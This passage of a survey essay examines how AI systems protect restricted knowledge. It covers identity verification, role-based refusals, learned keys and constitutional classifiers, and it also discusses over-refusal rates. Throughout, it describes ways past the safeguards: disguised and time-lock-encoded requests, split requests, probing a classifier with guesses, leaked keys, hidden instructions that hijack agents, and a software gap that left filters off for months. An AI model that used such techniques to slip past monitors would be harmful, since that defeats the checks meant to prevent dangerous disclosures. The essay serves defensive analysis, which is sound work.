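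The 0.85% figure is only a rough estimate, though Wybitul calls it an upper bound. Some of the search terms, such as "neuro", bring in conversations unrelated to pathogens, while the search could miss a question about a virus if its topic has an unrelated description. The data covers only the free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer service, so it leaves out companies that reach the model through their own software. The burden would also be uneven, because most users would never notice the check but a microbiologist might face it every day.

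The framework has other drawbacks. It links real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. A certificate that exists in one country may not exist in another, so a qualified researcher could have no way to prove their qualifications. The classifier will also sometimes put a harmless answer in a restricted category. Wybitul argues that providers can avoid making anyone worse off by demanding verification only where they would otherwise refuse. That seems right for reducing over-refusal, but stopping people from assembling dangerous knowledge out of permitted answers is harder, because the provider then has to restrict material that is currently open.

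Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Wybitul considers several classification methods, including an untried design that would store each category's knowledge in its own module.

### Giving the model the role and the rules

If the company's software has verified who Ana and Ben are, it could write their roles into the context and let the model apply the policy. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested how well models do this with databases, where software can compute the right answer. They used two collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each database. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. This gave 932 roles and about 55,000 question-role pairs.

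Klisura and colleagues compared three ways to have language models write a database query if the role permitted it and refuse otherwise. In the first, one model received the role, the policy and the question, and did everything in one step. In the second, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and another checked the query against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples from Spider with the correct decisions.

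They scored refusals with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall R (the share of forbidden requests refused):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. The table gives the results without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, with verifier | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, one step | BIRD, with verifier | BIRD, fine-tuned |
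|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The verifier helped every model here, but not in every test. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on Spider in one step and 0.78 with a verifier. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, where the training examples came from, but the advantage disappeared on BIRD. The fine-tuned Mistral model wrote correct queries for 76% of permitted questions on Spider and 34% on BIRD.

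Longer policies made every design worse. On BIRD, the F1 score of the version with a verifier fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones, and that of the fine-tuned model fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Klisura and colleagues report that the version with a verifier wrongly permitted 5.5% of queries under short policies and 33% under long ones. The 33% figure is hard to reconcile with the 97% recall they report for the same test, so the F1 scores are safer to rely on.

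Most errors came from requests that were partly allowed, such as a query joining an open table to a restricted one. In one example, a user who could see employees' names but not their salaries asked for the average salary in each department. The one-step model wrote the query, and the verifier caught it. Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. Similarly, some of the models that Jain and colleagues trained produced a refusal token and then answered.

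These are small or old models, and current ones would probably score higher. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the roles were genuine, the policy was in the prompt and nobody was trying to deceive the model. A database's own permission system would have made no mistakes, because a query names the tables and columns it uses.

Klisura and colleagues accept that the database should still enforce the policy, but they argue that the model should know it too, because an agent that ignores permissions may keep rewriting a query the database will never accept. In a simulation of 2,000 requests, checking permissions first cut model calls from 5,168 to 2,734. For the dye company's files, the model could make the first check and the kernel the final one. But if Process K is in the weights, no second system would catch the model's mistakes.

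### A password the model has learned

Another approach is to train the model to recognise a credential. *SudoLM* criticised one-size-fits-all refusals and teaches a model to release restricted knowledge when the prompt contains a secret key. In outline, the model is trained to prefer the full answer when a restricted question comes with the key, and a refusal when the same question comes without it. Ana would put the key in her prompt and get 62 °C, while Ben would get a refusal.

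If Ana pastes the key into a shared document, Ben can copy it and the model will treat him as it treats her. The company can't cancel the key by deleting a record, because the model's response to the key is trained into its weights. The company has to train the model to ignore the old key and accept a new one, test it again, and give the new key to everyone who had been issued the old one. Separate keys would show which employee's key had leaked, but the model would then have to learn one for each employee.

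Keeping the key hidden from users is safer. Klisura and colleagues describe a related method, sudoLLM, that adds a secret signal to the input according to the user's identity. The login system verifies Ana, and the chat software adds the signal to her message. Ana can't leak the signal because she never sees it, and the software can remove anything resembling it from what users type. The identification is then as reliable as the login.

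The decision still depends on the model's weights. A login program compares a password with a stored value and rejects it if one character is wrong. A model learns from examples to answer after certain text, and nothing guarantees that only the exact key will produce the answer. Ben might find a different input that gets the recipe out, and Carl might accidentally weaken the model's distinction between the key and other text the next time he fine-tunes it.

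### How AI companies verify users in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both do their verification outside the model and use the result to decide which model or safeguards each person gets. Anthropic uses this process to give some people Mythos instead of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can get access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

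The Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". This matters because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. An update in August 2026 restored most everyday health and educational questions, but requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to a less capable model. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic says it was setting up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists in partnership with the US government.

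In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals. Teams apply for the level that suits their work, and classifiers block fewer requests from those that qualify. Users of Mythos models also give up some privacy, since Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two levels. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is meant for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. Reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could improve others' security.

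With Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Red reduces refusals on both and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Organisations need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement. OpenAI considers factors such as biosafety and security controls when selecting them.

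A stolen account would give the thief all these privileges, so the companies also protect the login. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need to verify their identity and register a physical security key. IT Brief New Zealand reports that organisations can instead attest that their sign-in system resists phishing. In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic said it hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

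Verification is much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Requiring a biosafety certificate might not have excluded these scientists. *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* (Tom's Hardware) describes covert accounts that used American proxies and tried to avoid identification, so identity checks could still have made some of the activity harder.

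Classical access control has the same limit. Once Ana has clearance, the kernel gives her the recipe whether she wants to dye cloth or sell the file to a competitor. Companies deal with this through contracts, logs and the threat of dismissal, all of which depend on knowing whose account was used to get the file.

### Withdrawing access

Suppose Ana moves to the marketing department. If the recipe is in a database, an administrator can remove her permission with one command, and any later query she makes for it will fail, though she may remember the recipe or have kept a copy.

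How quickly the company can revoke Ana's access to Process K through a model depends on where it keeps the policy. If the model was trained to give Ana Process K, it will keep answering her until the company retrains and retests the model.

If the policy refers to roles instead, and trusted software writes each user's current role into the context, the company only has to update its staff directory. Li, Liu and colleagues' labels could work this way, with the software taking H from the directory at the start of every request. The software should also start a new conversation for Ana, because an old one may already contain the bath temperature.

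The model must then apply a role or policy it may not have been trained on. The fine-tuned models in Klisura and colleagues' experiments did badly at this. Their performance dropped from Spider to BIRD, but that change involved new databases as well as new permissions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of revocation alone. The experiments also kept every role fixed, so they did not test what happens when someone loses access.

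The commercial schemes avoid the problem by keeping permissions outside the model's weights. Even after approval for Daybreak, an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app it stays off until the user switches it on for a request. OpenAI can therefore apply standard safeguards to one person and reduced ones to a colleague without retraining the model. It could also set a deadline of 1 October 2026 for existing individual users to meet the new login requirements or lose their access.

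### Deciding without knowing who asked

Because what people say about themselves is unreliable, Linder and colleagues argue that a refusal policy for cybersecurity should be based on the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. Attackers then gain nothing by lying about their purpose, and honest users don't have to invent a convincing story.

They worked with security experts who labelled requests while deliberately ignoring stated intent. The experts compared pairs that looked alike but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the criteria until they separated them. This produced five questions:

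- How much of an attack would the model carry out?
- How much harm could the attack do?
- How much expertise does the response demonstrate?
- How much could it improve someone's defences?
- How often do legitimate users ask for this?

Linder and colleagues rated two requests for instructions on making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three existing frameworks for classifying attacks put both requests in the same category. Linder and colleagues rated the Windows request low in risk, within the ability of a junior security worker, and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request medium in risk, expert-level in difficulty, and quite uncommon among legitimate users. A developer could use these ratings to allow the first request and refuse the second without knowing anything about the person asking.

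A developer can also choose how strict to be. The most restrictive policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. More permissive policies use all five ratings. The last rating resembles Sun and colleagues' result that a monitor does the least damage by blocking what honest users ask for least.

The ratings depend on expert judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed about the expertise a request required or how common that expertise was. Linder and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to assign the ratings. The framework also rates one request at a time, so an attacker can still split a task into requests that each look harmless.

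The content of a request isn't enough to decide who may have Process K. Ana and Ben ask for the same five numbers, so any rule that ignores who they are must either give the recipe to both or refuse both. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues, judging the content can supply R, the labels a request requires, but not H, the labels the user holds. Judging content works better for requests that nobody should have answered, because then H makes no difference.

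Linder and colleagues object to relying on purposes that users state and nobody checks, but they support giving verified professionals access to capabilities that stay restricted for anonymous users. They suggest using their five ratings to write a separate policy for each level of verification.

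## Separate classifiers that read requests and answers

When Anthropic verifies a security professional and then blocks fewer of their requests, it can leave the main model unchanged and instead change the setting of a separate classifier, a second model that reads requests, answers or both and can block them. Ordinary software runs the classifier and acts on its score, so the model that holds the restricted knowledge no longer makes the final decision about releasing it.

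### From written rules to a stopped answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a system. It starts with a constitution, here a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted and what is restricted. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Rules about what is permitted are essential because they limit over-refusal. The dye company could permit textbook advice on dyeing and restrict the settings of Process K in any unit, language or code.

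A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known types of jailbreak, and another model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the combined data.

The input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. It looks for restricted requests and for attempts to agree on a code, since a coded answer might get past a check that reads only the answer.

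The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If z_t is the number it computes from the first t tokens, the score is

s_t = σ(z_t)

and the software stops the answer at the first token for which s_t is above a threshold T. Here are invented scores for an answer to Ben, with T = 0.5.

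| Answer so far | Score | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| The blue | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The blue in Process K | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The blue in Process K needs | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The blue in Process K needs a bath at | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The software stops the answer just before the temperature. To train the classifier to do this, Sharma and colleagues label each complete answer y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is not. The prediction at token t is

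p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

and the loss adds up −[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)] over all the tokens, plus a term for predicting the text itself, which keeps the training from drifting. The maximum is there because a stopped answer stays stopped, however low the later scores would have been. But with the maximum alone, the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. So ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

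This design suits long answers. The opening sentences of a dangerous procedure reveal little, so it does little harm if the score crosses the threshold a sentence late. But each setting in Process K is only a token or two, so the software would have to hold back every token until that token had been scored.

The company should also train the classifier to block any claim about the settings, right or wrong. If the classifier blocked only the true temperature, Ben could get the model to repeat his guesses and see which one the classifier stopped.

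### Results of the first tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype (red teaming), and about 183 actively participated. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

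However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers that cost less to run. They tested it on a fixed collection of attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, including 5,681 of kinds they had left out of the classifiers' training. The main model refused 14% of these with refusal training alone, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%.

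The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing power. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

The increase from 14% to 95% is strong evidence that a separate check can catch attacks that refusal training misses, since the main model was the same in both cases. But this test used a fixed set of attacks, which couldn't adapt to the defence. The people who spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks were working against the prototype, which refused 44% of all requests.

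These tests also measure how well classifiers protect hazardous expertise better than they measure how well classifiers protect a short secret. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. If the steps are independent, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting the details of all ten steps in a ten-step process. Ben needs only one good answer to get all of Process K, and participants did extract some forbidden answers.

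### Reading the answer in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways past this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer, although such disguises tend to make the model less capable. The disguises worked because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. A classifier would need to read both to tell, for example, that "the oven" in an answer means the dye bath.

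Their replacement, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. But it was larger than the old output classifier and had to read every answer, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, better classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 1/3 + 1/10 = 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything.

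The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activations. The main model has to compute these anyway, so the probe only needs to multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results:

s = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for a token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For one open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

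A single odd token could set off such a simple detector, so they average its output over 16 tokens during training. They also give the most weight in the loss to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, when a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same words, training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless in both.

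The probe did almost as well against a collection of recorded attacks as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the software combines the two outputs before applying σ:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attacker used one strategy to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

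| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attack queries | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

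The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses about 1% as much computing as the model it protects. The gain in security is less certain, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

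The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

Nobody in the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Their success suggests that a bounty can miss attacks that better-equipped people would find, though the footnote does not apply to the final system, against which 1,736 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty on the first generation of classifiers, while Sharma and colleagues report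 none, perhaps because they are describing different contests.

### Falling back to a less capable model

When a classifier fires, a system can send the request to a less capable model instead of refusing. If Claude Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the software sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which still answers the user but has less biological capability and can give less help to someone planning harm.

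This makes false alarms less harmful to honest users. Suppose an honest user loses the full value of an answer when refused, but only a fifth of it when given a fallback. The developer can then set a stricter threshold, accepting five times as many false alarms for the same total loss.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, deliberately blocking some that were very likely harmless as a safety margin. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while the classifier improved. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure does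 not measure how many such requests it now misses.

The launch followed Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults fairly closely. Anthropic denied access to a whole field, then permitted parts of it as the company learned to recognise them. As Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, the mistakes were easy to notice, because honest users could see when the system had switched models.

However, this default applies only to requests that the classifier first recognises as biology. Fable 5 fully answers any request that no classifier flags, so the system as a whole still allows requests by default. A true fail-safe default would send every request to the weaker model unless a classifier had recognised it as safe.

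### How far a classifier meets Anderson's requirements

A separate classifier is harder to tamper with than a refusal. Ben can't change its weights or its threshold. It does read his text, so he can still search for wording that gets a low score, but the same wording must also get the main model to reveal the recipe.

The company can also put different people in charge of the two models, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. If Carl fine-tunes the main model for the sales team and weakens its refusals, the separate classifier doesn't change. A linear probe is less independent, because Carl's training changes the activations it reads. The probes that Cao and colleagues tested still worked after ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody had designed that training to defeat them. None of this helps with an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without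 the classifier.

The design has a clear advantage in complete mediation. The output classifier reads every answer, whatever task Ben gave the model, whereas the graders that Yuan and colleagues used run only during training. The classifier can still miss a secret that the model reveals through its actions or over several conversations.

Only the code that compares a score with T and stops the answer can be verified, because the classifier itself is another neural network. The rules in its constitution are easy to read and criticise, but no program executes them. The classifier has only learned from examples that another model wrote to fit those rules.

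A separate classifier is at least easier to fix than the main model's own refusals, because a developer who finds a mistake can retrain the classifier without changing how the main model answers other requests.

### Two failures outside the classifier

Sharma and colleagues investigated an apparent universal jailbreak reported in their bounty programme and found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content. An error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

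That is roughly 100 words, more than enough for all five settings of Process K. The error was also in the part of the system that an engineer could have verified. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers should attack the whole deployment as well as the classifier.

The other failure lasted much longer. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

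The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an individual or small group seeking a known type of weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

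The cause was a flag intended for internal use. Traffic carrying it skipped the blocking, and the flag also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but nothing marked the suspicious ones or sent them to a reviewer. Anyone checking for alerts would have found none, whether or not someone had asked a dangerous question.

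Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have been dual-use but no clear misuse.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reasonable, because someone would probably need to ask questions for weeks to build a biological weapon. But the review relied on another model to find the suspicious transcripts, so it could have missed some.

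Anthropic published the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) while the gap was open. The report listed real-time classifiers among the protections against known types of chemical and biological weapon, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". According to The Next Web, that assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating for February to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

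The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, distinguishes getting through the classifiers with a jailbreak from getting around them. The red-teaming results above all measure how hard it is to get through. The contractors did not need a jailbreak, and no testing of the classifiers would have revealed the problem.

The software had delivered answers that no classifier had approved. A safer rule would require an approval for every piece of text:

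```
score = result from the classifier, if there is one
if score exists and score is at most T:
    release the next piece of the answer
else:
    stop
```

Under this rule, a flag that turned off the classifier would also have turned off the service. Contractors would have complained on the first day, instead of working without the check for eleven months. The drawback is that the whole service stops whenever the classifier breaks down.

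Refusal training has an advantage here because it is part of the weights. Every copy of the model includes it, and an engineer can't forget to connect it.

A few contractors at data-labelling vendors gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's models by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

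Anthropic deliberately exempts some vetted users from the classifiers. In principle, an outsider could hide instructions in a web page and hijack an exempt user's AI agent when it reads the page. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help with biological weapons this way. According to ai.rud.is, the company argues that thieves already have a financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, yet no large operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have noticed a successful operation.

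### How much a second check adds

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the first:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose refusals and a classifier each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they miss 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one attack in 10,000. But if 30% of the attacks that beat the refusals also beat the classifier, together they miss 1% × 30% = 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. The classifier still cuts successful attacks by 70%, but 30 times as many get through as would if the failures were independent.

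Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the prompts from their bounty programme. Even without any safeguards, only about 16% of the attacks succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them through. The success rate was about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well.

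There are good reasons to expect classifiers to share failures. If the company's constitution omitted the cooling rate, every classifier trained on it could fail to catch that information. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on another classifier's scores, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. Even so, on recorded attacks, the probe's scores matched the separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers.

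During the eleven-month gap, one flag disabled both blocking and logging, an extreme case of a shared failure. Logging is normally a second layer, because a later review might catch an attack that escaped the block. Here it was off too, so it did nothing to limit the damage.

Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past traffic to look for jailbreaks. This review can lead Anthropic to close an account before someone has finished weeks of dangerous work but, unlike blocking, it happens too late to keep Ben from reading a recipe.

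Ben has to beat both the refusals and the classifier to get an answer, but in a cascade he has to beat only one of the stages. If the first stage misses his request, the second never reads it. With two independent stages that each miss 1% of attacks, the cascade misses 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost twice as many as either stage alone. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold for suspicion. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe sends about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one that the system flags.

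## Whether a weaker classifier can judge what the model says

A classifier adds to the cost of every exchange it reads, so developers make it much smaller than the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues built one from Claude Haiku 4.5 to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model. If Ben can word a question about Process K so that the main model understands it and the classifier doesn't, he may get his answer. This risk is the main argument for letting the model that has the knowledge decide whether to answer.

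### Requests that only the larger model can read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this argument into theorems. They consider a powerful, untrusted model with a filter that reads each prompt first. The filter's designers can try any prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations and must run much faster than the model. It must also let ordinary prompts through, because otherwise it could block everything.

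The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device from 1996 that hides a message until the recipient has done a set amount of computing. In the original version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes. In a toy example with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. They divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes far too large for a solver to work out from n. The theorems assume that solvers can't find another shortcut. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have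 long relied on it.

In the first theorem, the attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle and uses the puzzle to choose the words of a harmless-looking prompt. The puzzle looks like the random numbers that text generators normally use to choose words, so the prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and answers the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model and such prompts exist for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. Any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the attacker's prompts from the harmless ones. The model behaves normally on almost all harmless prompts, so ordinary testing would probably not expose it. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the filter fails even when it has more computing time than the model.

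The second main theorem concerns filters that read the answer as well as the prompt, and it holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies when neither the filter nor the model can measure the harm in an answer, as with a complicated business plan whose effects appear only later. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the first model's. Like the second model, the measure is artificial, since it works by solving a puzzle hidden in the answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if the filter could compute the measure, the measure would itself be a filter.

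This theorem doesn't fit Process K well. An answer is a leak if Ben can get the settings from it. The company knows the settings, so it can tell a classifier what to look for. The theorem fits hazardous expertise better, because recognising that an unfamiliar procedure would work may take nearly as much skill as devising it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the company could use the filter instead, and would still need some reason to trust it. But an equally capable filter could still be useful, because two models with different training and different administrators could provide separation of privilege, at roughly twice the cost.

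### What the theorems imply for real models

The model in the first theorem searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside filter is supposed to work with any model, so one model that defeats it refutes a general guarantee.

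That is a fair reply to anyone who promises such a guarantee. But an ordinary model does not look for hidden puzzles, so Ben would have to tell it how to undo his disguise, and the classifier can read those instructions too. Even if the classifier can't decode the message, it can block any message that is partly unreadable. This would be a fail-safe default, but it would also block some honest users who send unusual text. The disguise in the theorem avoids this defence because nothing in the prompt looks unusual, but it works only on a model that somebody has built or trained to find it.

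Many real filters let through some text they can't read. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots with simple disguises that the main models could undo. In small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreaks, Ball and colleagues found that the open filter Llama Guard 2 let through 34% undisguised and 66% to 88% disguised, depending on the disguise. Another open filter, ShieldGemma, let through 79% undisguised and 78% to 92% disguised. Both filters date from 2024 and are small, with 8 billion and 2 billion weights, so these figures are poor evidence about the best classifiers of 2026.

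Giving filters more computing power may not fully solve the problem. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that the rate of harmful answers fell as filters got more computing power, but levelled off above zero. They used keywords to identify harm, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error.

None of this shows that the model's own judgment is any better. In the first theorem, the model reads the hidden request and obeys it, so its judgment fails along with the filter's. A model that understands a request can refuse it, as OpenAI's o1 did after decoding one written in cipher. But in tests by Sharma and colleagues, the weaker classifiers caught many requests that the main model understood well enough to answer.

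### Programs that no filter can classify

Glukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about filters in the 2023 paper that introduced mosaic prompts, but they argued from Rice's theorem. The theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has a particular behaviour.

Suppose Ben asks the model for a program, and the company forbids programs that print Process K. The model might write one that runs a long search and prints Process K only if the search ends. To classify the program correctly, a filter has to determine whether the search will end, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

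Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because real answers have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the limit more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any text of any length, an error-free filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Without such an algorithm, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar proof for programs that an AI agent tries to run, and shows that no finite blacklist can catch all the dangerous ones.

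If length is limited, a perfect filter exists, because it could simply be a finite list of verdicts, but no general method can construct the filter for every limit. A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error.

A low average error is little comfort if someone is looking for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

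expected loss ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer through, and λ is the smallest loss this causes. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and losing Process K costs $2 million. The expected loss is then at least $2 per use, however well the filter handles everyone else.

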